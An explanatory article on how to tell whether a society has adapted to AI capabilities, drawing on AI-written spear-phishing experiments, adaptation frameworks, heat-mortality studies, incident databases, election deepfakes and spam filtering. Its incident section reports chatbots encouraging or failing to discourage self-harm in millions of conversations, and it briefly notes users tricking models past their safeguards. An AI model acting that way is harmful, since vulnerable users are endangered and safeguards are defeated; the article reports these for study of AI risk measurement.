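# Indicators that a society has adapted to a newly deployed AI capability

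## What it means for a society to adapt to an AI capability

A society adapts to an artificial intelligence (AI) capability when it changes in ways that reduce the harm people can expect from that capability, which is already in circulation. The changes may be technical, such as a filter that catches fraudulent messages, or they may be new office procedures, habits of checking, or laws. Nobody can observe adaptation directly, so people must judge it by indicators, which are observable quantities that stand in for it. Whether a society has adapted matters to AI developers and regulators because a capability that would do great damage in an unprepared society may be tolerable in a prepared one.

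Spear phishing is email fraud in which the sender tailors the message to one recipient, usually to get a password or a click on a malicious link. It used to be expensive because someone had to research each victim. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when language models, the software behind chatbots, do that work. The experiment involved about 7,700 people in a university's phishing awareness training. The researchers' software searched the web for each person's address, summarised the first five results in a short profile and wrote an email to fit it. Recipients clicked on 10.0% of these emails, compared with 3.9% of generic phishing emails. They clicked on 24.2% of the emails that the researchers personalised by hand, but a hundred of those took nearly twelve hours to write. The software's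 emails cost about three cents each. The university's commercial filter flagged one email out of 3,949.

The exact size of the effect is a little unclear. The paper gives a factor of 2.74 over generic phishing, while *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the team's Berlin institute, BIFOLD, gives 2.4. In a much smaller experiment with 101 people, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found AI emails level with those of human experts, at 54%, against 12% for a control group. The absolute rates depend a lot on the setting, but both studies found that tailored AI email beats the ordinary kind by a wide margin.

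Suppose criminals in two countries have this same software at the same price. In one country, a clerk clicks and types in her password, and the thieves get into her employer's files. In the other, the clerk does the same, but the thieves can't log in without a second proof of identity. Her account reaches only the few files she needs, staff phone a known number before paying a new supplier, and an insurer covers whatever the thieves still take. The second country has adapted, even though the emails are just as good there. The click rate could be identical in both countries, so a single measure can easily fail to show the difference.

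### Five steps from a capability to its harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of adaptation: adjusting other aspects of society to reduce the expected negative impacts of AI, while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. If phishing losses fell because a developer had withdrawn its model, society would be safer but would not have adapted, because the available capabilities would have changed.

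Bernardi and colleagues then break the path to harm into five steps, and sort protective measures by the step they come just before. Spear phishing is their own running example:

| Step | In the phishing case | Measures that act just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing personal emails | Train the model to refuse such requests, or do not build it |
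| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | Release it in stages; offer it only through the developer's servers; cut off abusers |
| Use | A criminal sends tailored emails to a firm's staff | **Avoidance:** make staff contact details harder to find; punish offenders |
| Initial harm | The criminal gets into sensitive files | **Defence:** train staff, flag suspect emails, restrict who can open the files |
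| Impact | The criminal sells an arms maker's secrets to a foreign state | **Remedy:** keep false documents among the real ones, so that the stolen set misleads |

The measures in the first two rows are capability-modifying interventions because they change which AI capabilities exist or who can use them. Only the measures in the last three rows are adaptation. The paper compares this split to the difference between cutting emissions and building flood defences in climate policy.

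Punishment comes after the crime but counts as avoidance because it deters people beforehand. How a measure is classified also depends on which event one picks as the initial harm. In the paper, that event is the break-in to the files, so a second proof of identity at login is a defence. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay that Bernardi wrote to accompany the paper, the initial harm is the theft of the password, so the same login check would have to count as a remedy. The paper concedes that one can map a real case onto the chain in several equally valid ways. That is harmless for brainstorming, the scheme's intended use, but matters more for measurement, since two people who count different events as "the harm" can look at one country and report opposite trends.

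The lower half of the chain can be read as a multiplication. Losses from phishing equal the number of emails sent, times the share that get the sender in, times the average damage per break-in. In an invented example, a million emails with a success rate of one in a thousand and damage of $10,000 per break-in cause $10 million in losses. Avoidance lowers the number of emails, defence lowers the success rate, and remedy lowers the damage. Halving all three would cut the loss to $1.25 million, so moderate improvements at each stage can combine into a large reduction.

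Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons why keeping a capability away from criminals gets harder. Training costs fall. GPT-3, a language model from the developer OpenAI, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another firm offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Users can also remove safeguards or trick the model into bypassing them. Restrictions affect legitimate users too, since a model that refuses to discuss virology frustrates medical students as well as would-be bioterrorists. The phishing experiment supports the first two reasons. Czybik and colleagues used only freely downloadable models on their own hardware, so no provider could have refused the request or closed the account.

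Official thinking has moved the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written with more than a hundred contributors, puts downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It also makes societal resilience a fourth pillar of safety research because prevention alone is not enough. Restriction is still useful. Bernardi and colleagues want both restriction and adaptation, and they recommend restricting access through staged release because it gives a society more time to adapt.

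### Resilience as the ability to do it again

That time is useful only if people use it to respond. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps. First, people identify and assess a risk. Second, they look for possible responses and weigh them, including how much they would hinder beneficial uses. Third, they put the chosen responses in place and measure whether they work. The cycle then restarts with an assessment of the remaining risk.

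The phishing study covers roughly the first step and part of the second. It established the size of the threat and recommended that institutions publish fewer needless personal details, include personalised phishing in staff training, and limit what any one compromised account can access. To complete the cycle, the university would have to adopt some of these measures and repeat the experiment with the same software to see whether fewer people clicked or fewer clicks could give an attacker useful access.

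Resilience here means a society's capacity to keep repeating the cycle, which it must do because the capability keeps changing. Czybik and colleagues expect better models to close some of the gap to the 24.2% that human writers achieved, and a workplace that copes with today's emails may not cope with the ones those models write. A society can have adapted to one capability but have little resilience, for example if a single supplier fixed the problem for everyone. It can also be highly resilient and still unprepared for a capability that appeared last month. Adaptation and resilience therefore need different evidence. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), for instance, is an attempt to measure resilience with standardised data.

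The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines adaptation more narrowly than Bernardi and colleagues do. It divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting, where "adapting" covers only changes that make a society less vulnerable to the next shock. A login check that a firm installs before any attack is therefore resistance in the report's scheme, but adaptation under Bernardi and colleagues' definition. The wider definition is more useful for judging whether a society is ready for a capability. The report also finds little concrete evidence on whether resilience measures work against AI risks, so the measuring half of the third step is mostly still to be done.

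Implementation can also stall. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its harms. Societies may have much less time to respond to AI. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period after people know that a misusable capability is coming and before it becomes widespread.

### Ogburn's half-century

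In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called such delays "cultural lag". He distinguished a society's material culture (its tools, factories and goods) from its adaptive culture (the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions). He argued that the material culture usually changes first and the adaptive culture follows, sometimes many years later. He thought a society could in principle prepare the adjustment in advance, but that this would take a very high degree of planning and prediction.

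Ogburn's main example was the industrial accident. When most people farmed or worked with hand tools, accidents at work were few, and the common law of negligence, under which the injured person sued whoever was at fault, handled them tolerably well. Machine industry caused many more injuries, while the courts gave employers three strong defences: that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, that he had been careless himself, or that a fellow worker was to blame. In a New York study of 902 accidents that Ogburn cites, 44% of the injured received nothing, not even medical expenses. Workers' compensation laws replaced the lawsuit with an almost automatic payment based on the injury. No American state had such a law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 did by the start of 1922.

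To measure the lag, Ogburn needed to date its start and end. He put the end at around 1915, by which time most of the heavily industrial states had compensation laws. The start was harder to date because nobody had counted accidents in the early years, so he used substitutes such as coal output, railway mileage and the number of men in industrial work. About 3.5 million men did such work in 1870. At the 1913 death rate of roughly one per thousand, some 3,500 of them would have died at work that year, which he thought ample reason for a law. He concluded that the need arose between 1850 and 1870 and that the lag was about half a century. Ignorance does not explain the lag, since Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. One cause he lists is that one class felt the need for a change that the whole society had to enact.

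Half a century is one estimate from one country, and it would be a mistake to apply it to AI. The method is more instructive, including its weaknesses. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a later history of the idea, reports that critics attacked the concept as subjective. Their criticism is understandable, because the starting date rests on Ogburn's opinion of when a law *should* have existed. Ogburn himself acknowledged that the degree of adjustment was often a matter of argument. The end date marks when legislatures acted, which does not show whether fewer workers were then hurt or ruined. Ogburn did report that accidents at a group of iron and steel plants became about half as frequent between 1912 and 1917, but he added that the laws were not the only cause.

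### Three things that look like adaptation

Wide adoption is one of them. A society can use a technology everywhere and still take the full harm from it. Bernardi's essay gives the example of motor vehicles: road deaths rose along with the number of vehicles until about 1970, and then fell while the number of vehicles went on growing. Only the fall is a sign of adaptation. (Even there the case is mixed. Speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving changed society, but crumple zones changed the car, and their nearest equivalent in AI would be a safeguard built into the model.)

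Public acceptance is a change in attitude, and attitudes can change while the harm stays the same. Office workers may stop being alarmed by AI-written fraud, which a survey would detect, but still click on fraudulent links as often as before. Conversely, people with excellent protection from a threat may still dislike it.

Resignation is a bigger problem for anyone reading the numbers because it can move them in the same direction as real adaptation. Victims who expect no help stop reporting, and recorded losses fall. Similarly, *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), from the American workplace safety regulator OSHA, warns that factory workers may give up reporting hazards when managers do not respond. People can also withdraw. If staff ignore every email from a stranger, phishing losses fall, but so does business from new customers. Whether this counts as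 adaptation depends on whether the lost business is counted as part of the harm.

### Where to look, and when the signal arrives

Signs of adaptation can appear in detection tools, institutional procedures, public literacy, and norms and law. In the phishing case, detection tools include filters that recognise fraudulent emails, and institutional procedures include a rule that someone must phone before paying a new supplier. Public literacy is recipients' ability to tell a fraudulent message from a genuine one. Norms and law determine whether people condemn the practice, whether prosecutors pursue it and who bears the loss. These four categories do not correspond one-to-one with avoidance, defence and remedy, because a single law may deter some criminals and also compensate the victims of others.

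A leading indicator changes before the harm does, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. For example, the share of a firm's accounts that require a second proof of identity is a leading indicator, and the money the firm loses to phishing is a lagging one. OSHA gives the example of an assembly line where workers keep tripping over tools. The number of times a week that workers clear the floor is the leading indicator, and the number of falls is the lagging one. In one of OSHA's scenarios, the workers clear the floor every afternoon as planned, but the clutter is back by morning and the falls continue, so someone who tracked only the leading indicator would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

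Relying on the lagging indicator alone is no better. Britain's Health and Safety Executive objects in its guide for chemical plants, *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), that managers who do so learn of a weakness only after something has gone wrong, and that chance often decides whether the failure is minor or catastrophic. It recommends "dual assurance", which means tracking one leading and one lagging indicator for every important safeguard. The lagging indicator can include near misses as well as injuries, since a near miss also shows that a safeguard has failed. For phishing, a near miss would be a stolen password that the login check then blocked.

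The borrowing from industrial safety has a limit because phishers, unlike clutter on a factory floor, respond to defences. A leading indicator that tracked the harm well last year may stop tracking it once phishers find a way around the safeguard it counts.

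## Measuring whether the same capability now does less harm

The most direct indicator of adaptation is how much harm a capability does relative to how widely it is available. The phishing calculation in the previous section began with the number of emails. To separate adaptation from the mere spread of a tool, the calculation has to begin a step earlier, with the number of people who have it:

**harm = availability × harmful attempts per unit of availability × share of attempts that succeed × damage per success**

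Avoidance, defence and remedy act on the last three factors, in that order. Multiplied together, these factors give the harm rate, for example the harm per user. A society has adapted if the harm rate falls while the capability itself stays the same. Here is an invented fraud tool over two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 30 million |
| Harmful attempts per user | 0.01 | 0.01 |
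| Share of attempts that succeed | 2% | 1% |
| Damage per success | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total harm** | **$10 million** | **$15 million** |
| **Harm per user** | **$1.00** | **$0.50** |

Total harm rose by half in the second year, to $15 million. With the first year's defences it would have been $30 million, so adaptation saved $15 million. Readers need the harm rate to tell whether defences improved, and the total to tell how much people still lose.

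The harm rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to adaptation. Criminals may be overrepresented among a new tool's early users. If the 20 million newcomers in the example were all honest, attempts per user would drop by two thirds even though nobody had deterred any fraudsters. A developer might also add a refusal filter, which changes the capability. Conversely, a better model can raise the success rate and hide real improvements in defence.

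### Deaths on hot days

Climate economists have spent longer on a similar problem, which is whether a given amount of heat kills fewer people than it used to. Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016), in *Adapting to Climate Change*, answered this for the United States over the twentieth century. They digitised old records of monthly deaths in each state to build a series from 1900 to 2004, then matched it to daily temperatures.

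The economists compared each state's death rate in, say, July with its rate in the Julys of other years. Medicine, incomes and the age of the population all changed over the century, so they removed the effects of anything that changed across the whole country in the same month, as well as each state's own gradual trend. The remaining differences were mostly due to chance variation in the weather. If one July had three more very hot days than another, the extra deaths measured the effect of the heat. They added up the effect over two months so that deaths the heat had only brought forward by a week or two would largely cancel out.

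Between 1931 and 1959, one extra day with an average temperature above 90°F (32°C) raised a state's death rate for the month by 2.16%. Between 1960 and 2004, it raised the rate by 0.34%. In a state where 1,000 people die in a normal July, one such day would have caused about 22 extra deaths in the earlier period and about three in the later one. The effect of all days above 80°F fell by 75%, so they caused about 20,000 fewer deaths a year than they would have if the earlier effects had persisted.

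To find the cause, Barreca and colleagues tested whether heat killed fewer people in states and years with more household electricity, doctors per person or home air conditioning. Only air conditioning showed a protective effect. The share of households with it rose from 12% in 1960 to 87% in 2004. They estimate that going from no coverage to full coverage reduces the effect of a day above 90°F on mortality by about 2.1 percentage points, nearly all of the pre-1960 effect.

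Nobody assigned air conditioners at random, so the economists say they cannot rule out that something else that spread alongside them was responsible. They did check several things that should be true if air conditioning was the cause. Air conditioning made no difference to deaths on cooler days, protected people over 65 more than younger people, and reduced deaths from heart and lung disease but not from car accidents.

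Sera, Hashizume and colleagues (2020), in *Air Conditioning and Heat-related Mortality*, attribute much less of the decline in heat deaths to air conditioning than Barreca and colleagues do. They studied 311 places in four countries between 1972 and 2009. In the American ones, the share of summer deaths due to heat fell from 1.70% to 0.53%, but air conditioning explained only 16.7% of the fall. Some of the disagreement may come from the dates, since about half of the decline that Barreca and colleagues found for the hottest days came between the 1950s and the 1960s, before Sera's data begin. Both teams found that heat became much less deadly, so we can be fairly sure that a society has adapted and still be unsure how, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy its success.

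Heat deaths are also a favourable case. In *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?*, Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2024) looked for the same kind of change in 21 outcomes, including crop yields, crime and storm damage. Sensitivity to the climate fell in six, rose in five and showed no statistically significant change in the other ten. An average can also mislead because people may adapt to some temperatures and not to others, according to a World Bank blog post on such methods. Similarly, office staff might learn to spot crude scam emails and still fall for tailored ones.

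The method transfers only partly to AI. A 90°F day in 1935 was as hot as one in 1995, but AI models change every few months. Criminals also adapt to defences, whereas the weather does not change in response to air conditioning. Repeating a test with a stored copy of the same model keeps the capability constant, but it does not show what criminals have switched to since.

### The same calculation for cars, chatbots and scams

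In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to real AI harms. They estimate the harm and the exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) in two periods and compare how fast each grew. They call the trend "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" if both rise. They also simulate the errors in their estimates to see how often the label would change, and they give no label when the data are too poor.

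Self-driving cars are their clearest case. American regulators recorded 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the distance driven rose from an estimated 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and the "mitigating" label received a weight of 91%. However, the companies presumably improved their software between the two years, so better cars may explain more of the fall than any change in society.

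The reason for the fall is clearer for chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The rate of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%, which again counts as "mitigating". The estimate extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and the rate fell because OpenAI's newer models responded better. This is a capability-modifying intervention, so users were safer per conversation even though society had not adapted.

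The method did not work for investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI), and Mengesha and colleagues were right to leave this case unclassified. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but it counted how many mentioned AI only in its 2025 report (about 4,400, with losses of $632 million). Nobody knows how many scam attempts people received. The team thinks it more likely than not that attempts grew faster than losses, which they say would suggest that people are learning to avoid the scams. But if scammers can make a fake video for almost nothing, they will also send it to people who were never likely to pay, and the success rate will fall even if nobody has learned anything.

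### Why harm might be low anyway

Even when the capability has not changed, there are at least four rival explanations for low or falling harm.

Losses may be low because attackers have not taken up the tool, in which case nobody has tested the defences. This could explain why OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2, an early language model. Researchers can check by looking for attempts instead of losses, for example in the accounts that AI companies ban, in criminal marketplaces, or in the messages that arrive at decoy email addresses. For cybercrime, Mengesha and colleagues cite reports of an underground market in AI attack tools in 2025, and an analysis of 793 actors who broke Anthropic's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor had sought help with about 15 different attack techniques. A lack of interest among hackers can therefore no longer explain low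 losses from AI-assisted hacking.

Victims may also not report the harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite an estimate, from surveys between 2005 and 2017, that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private consumer organisation). The trend in complaints is still informative if a share like this stays constant, but if it drops from 5% to 4%, recorded fraud falls by a fifth even though the number of victims is the same. Surveying a random sample of the population every year about whether they lost money to fraud would show whether fraud had fallen or only the reporting of it.

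A third possibility is that the harm has moved. A bank that blocks suspicious transfers may send thieves to the customers of a less careful bank. Burke and colleagues deal with the equivalent problem in climate data, where average harm can fall because people have moved to cooler places. They hold the pattern of exposure at its starting level and let only the effect of heat change, then do the reverse. A fraud analyst could likewise calculate thieves' success rate for a fixed mix of targets. A simpler check is whether total losses across all banks and payment methods also fell.

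Finally, people may have overrated the capability. To test this, researchers can compare what attackers achieve with it to what the same attackers could do without it. Czybik and colleagues did this for phishing and found that the AI emails did much better than generic ones, so this explanation fails there. Adaptation, by contrast, should bring harm down from an earlier level, or keep it lower in well-defended places than in badly defended ones. If harm was low everywhere from the start, overrating or low uptake is the more likely explanation.

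### The election deepfakes of 2024 and 2026

The elections of 2024 are a good test because so many people had predicted harm. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term risk to the world and warned that AI was making it worse. The feared effects of deepfakes on the elections mostly did not appear.

The best-known count is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They went through all 78 cases of AI use in elections worldwide that the magazine WIRED had collected, and coded each by whether someone intended to deceive. A fake recording of a candidate saying something he never said counted as deceptive. A parody, a chatbot's honest mistake or a candidate's openly translated speech did not. In 39 of the 78 cases they found no deceptive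 intent. One of these involved a Californian candidate with laryngitis who used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. (An early version of the essay said that "most" uses were not deceptive, which the authors corrected. If one leaves out four financial scams, the figure is 39 of 74.)

They then estimated what each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost to make without AI, for instance with a photo editor or a voice actor. Every estimate was a few hundred dollars at most. One of the supposed AI videos had used a hired actor.

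This is partly because most people who wanted to deceive voters used older methods. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the American election, found "cheap fakes", made without AI, seven times as often as AI content. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the count of 78 may be incomplete, but a separate list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries.

There are two explanations for this. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distributing a fake has always been harder than making one, and that partisans who want to believe it will accept a crude one. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes this emphasis on cost and distribution. It says influencers and political consultants made their AI use obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational damage. If so, laws and norms were reducing the number of deceptive attempts, which is avoidance. But much of that protection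 may predate the technology, in which case it would show that society was prepared but not necessarily that it had changed.

The most famous case fits either account. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that the audio cost one dollar and took 20 minutes to make, and that the consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The case stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. Rules against such calls had also existed for years.

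The case that the threat was overrated is fairly strong, with some reservations. The difference between one dollar and a few hundred is trivial for a single fake but large for someone who wants thousands. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted in earlier essays that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, and they coded the cases themselves, so an independent recount would be useful. However, the timing supports them. People voiced very similar fears before the 2020 American election, and those did not come true either, so there was no earlier peak of harm for adaptation to reduce.

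Unreported and displaced harm are harder to exclude. A list drawn largely from known, public cases will miss a fake recording that circulates in a private chat group. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes did seem effective at stirring up hostility between parties, an effect that a search for changed votes would not detect. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside sexual deepfakes and the "liar's dividend", a politician's chance to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. A count of fakes also doesn't show whether voters could recognise them, which has to be tested with experiments on discernment.

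The 2024 elections are weak evidence of adaptation. The simplest reading is that few people tried to deceive voters with AI, and those who did gained little over older methods.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 differed in at least one respect, because campaigns had clearly taken up the tool. By early October, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) had found many ads that did not disclose their use of AI, since disclosure rules vary from state to state. The $80 million comes to about $470,000 per ad, presumably most of it for airtime, which supports the view that distribution is the expensive part. By late October the number of identified ads had passed 200, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026), which also notes that no federal rule covered them. Some were attack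 ads, with scenes of defaced Bibles and upscale dinners, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026).

These figures are not comparable with the 78 cases of 2024, because WIRED collected notable uses of all kinds worldwide, while the 2026 counts cover political ads in one country. They also date from before the vote and measure attempts, so we can't tell from them whether anyone was misled. But they make the 2026 election a better test, because if careful studies find little harm, low uptake will no longer easily explain it.

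### AI incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents could supply data for the harm side of the formula. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit cases, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 in 2026. They also found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" (events that could plausibly have led to harm) in a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

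*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper treats the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work, but the counts alone cannot support that conclusion. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 300 million to 850 million during 2025, so incidents per user may well have fallen. A falling ratio would not show adaptation either, because the share of harm that is recorded in the databases also changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper suggests that growing under-reporting is probably much the stronger bias, which would make AI look safer per use than it is.

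An incident enters a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, records it and tells someone who will publish it. Sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries easily meet these conditions. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event to report. The databases also over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents.

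Duplicates and general entries can inflate incident counts. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they got eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to at least 10,000 because of two general entries. One drew on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide, self-harm and other harms.

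Reports of harm can arrive months after the event, so the latest period tends to look safer than it was. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes estimating the missing reports from past delays and using Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from bursts of media attention. These corrections help, but they cannot account for types of harm that nobody reports.

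For now, the databases are most useful as a minimum count and as a source of detailed cases. The self-driving crash figures are better because American regulators require companies to report crashes. Existing AI reporting laws will not produce a comparable public record. The European Union's AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents, but does not require the authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers and the most serious events, and it does not require public disclosure either.

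## Spam filters and caller authentication

Email spam is probably the best-documented case of a society adapting to a cheap way of bothering people. There are more than twenty years of figures on what spammers send, what filters stop and what the business earns, a much longer record than exists for AI incidents. Phone calls are a useful comparison, because American phone companies installed a defence similar to one of email's and robocalls (automated calls, often with a recorded message) continued at nearly the same rate.

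### From blocklists to signatures

The first common defence, in the late 1990s, was the blocklist, a shared list of the internet addresses of computers that send spam. A mail server checks each incoming connection against the list and refuses any listed address. Blocklists are cheap and still useful, but a spammer can evade them by moving to another computer. By 2008 many spammers were using botnets, which are networks of other people's infected computers, and one major blocklist held four to six million addresses at a time.

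The next filters checked the text of each message, at first using rules that programmers wrote by hand. The programmer Paul Graham reported in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam but also flagged 1.2% of his genuine mail. After six months of writing such rules, he found the last few percent of spam very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more genuine mail. He then switched to a Bayesian filter, which uses Bayes' rule of probability to calculate the weight of each word from example emails.

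The filter starts from two piles of old mail, one spam and one genuine. In an example of Graham's, "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and in 3 of 500 genuine ones, so its score is

**(200/1000) ÷ (200/1000 + 3/500) = 0.971**

For a new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

**probability of spam = p₁p₂…p₁₅ ÷ [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₁₅)]**

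Suppose only two words count, "cash" and "describe". With "cash" alone, the message has a 97% probability of being spam. "Describe" never occurred in Graham's 4,000 spam messages, so it got his minimum score of 0.01. Combining the two scores gives 0.00971 ÷ (0.00971 + 0.02871), or about 25%, far below the 90% at which Graham's filter classifies a message as spam.

Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 on his own mail and flagged nothing genuine. A filter from 1998 had caught 92% of spam with a false positive rate of 1.16%, according to his *Better Bayesian Filtering*.

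Graham wanted each person to train their own filter, partly because spammers would struggle to write a message that could get past thousands of different filters. Large mail providers also pooled their users' data. When enough Gmail users mark a message as spam, Google can divert it from everyone else's inbox.

Three standards help detect forged sender addresses, which reading the message does not reveal. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks whether a domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to accept, quarantine or reject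 mail that fails.

Adoption was slow where nobody required it. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on 56.5% of 12 million domains, years after the standard appeared. But when the American government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC in 2017, adoption among them rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

Google had a similar effect on private senders. After it began to require some form of authentication in 2022, the number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received fell by 75%, according to Kumaran's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023). In February 2024 Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders, which Gmail defines as anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day. These senders must authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscription and keep spam complaints below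 a set rate. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024, according to Google figures cited in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025, including outright rejections, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

Part of that 65% must come from honest companies that corrected their settings, and a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it correctly, so the figure doesn't measure a fall in spam. The standards establish where a message came from, which helps mostly because a bad reputation then attaches to the right sender.

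The law probably did less. The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 bans false sender information and misleading subject lines and requires a way to opt out, but it lets a company send the first email without consent. It was also unlikely to deter people who run botnets, since they are already breaking more serious laws. In 2002, when the US had only state spam laws, Graham suggested that stricter laws might not reduce what spammers send but would help filters, because semi-respectable spammers would have to include standard legal wording that filters easily recognise.

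### How often a flag is right

A false positive rate of 1% or 5% may sound low, but its effect depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are bad. Take 100,000 messages of which 1% are bad, and two detectors:

| | Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | Catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad messages flagged (of 1,000) | 950 | 999 |
| Genuine messages flagged (of 99,000) | 4,950 | 99 |
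| **Share of flags that are right** | **16%** | **91%** |

Five out of six of the first detector's flags are wrong because genuine messages outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even the small share it flags by mistake outnumbers the bad messages it catches. If half of the messages were bad, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right.

A detector's flags become less reliable as the harm it targets becomes rarer, even if the detector doesn't change. This problem has been smaller for spam filters than for detectors of rarer things, such as tailored phishing or synthetic media, because spam has made up about half of all email or more for most of the filters' history.

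Graham thought that losing a genuine email to a false positive was about ten times as bad for most users as receiving a spam message. He also noticed that better filters make each false positive more dangerous, because people stop checking the spam folder.

### Sent mail and delivered mail

The security firm Kaspersky estimated that spam made up about 85% of all email in 2009 and 47% in 2024. By that measure, adaptation has looked half finished for years.

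Spam makes up a much smaller share of the mail delivered than of the mail sent. In October 2023, Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security products, wrote that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. If a user is sent 100 genuine emails and 100 spam messages a day, half of the mail sent is spam, but a filter that stops 99.9% of spam lets only one spam message into the inbox every ten days.

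Spam's share of delivered email is a better indicator of how well users are protected than its share of sent email, which mostly measures what spammers attempt. The share sent can even rise because filters have improved. If a filter goes from stopping 99% of spam to stopping 99.5%, half as much gets through, and a spammer who wants to reach the same number of readers has to send twice as much.

A weakness of the share delivered is that providers measure their own performance. Google can't count a bad message that its software missed and no user reported. The remaining 0.1% also isn't a random sample, since the messages that get through are likely to be better made. Even 0.1% of 15 billion messages a day is about 15 million.

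### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

In 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, one of the big botnets, to find out how many people respond to spam. They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders to Storm's infected computers, and changed the links in the outgoing spam so that they led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. One campaign advertised a pharmacy:

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
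|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

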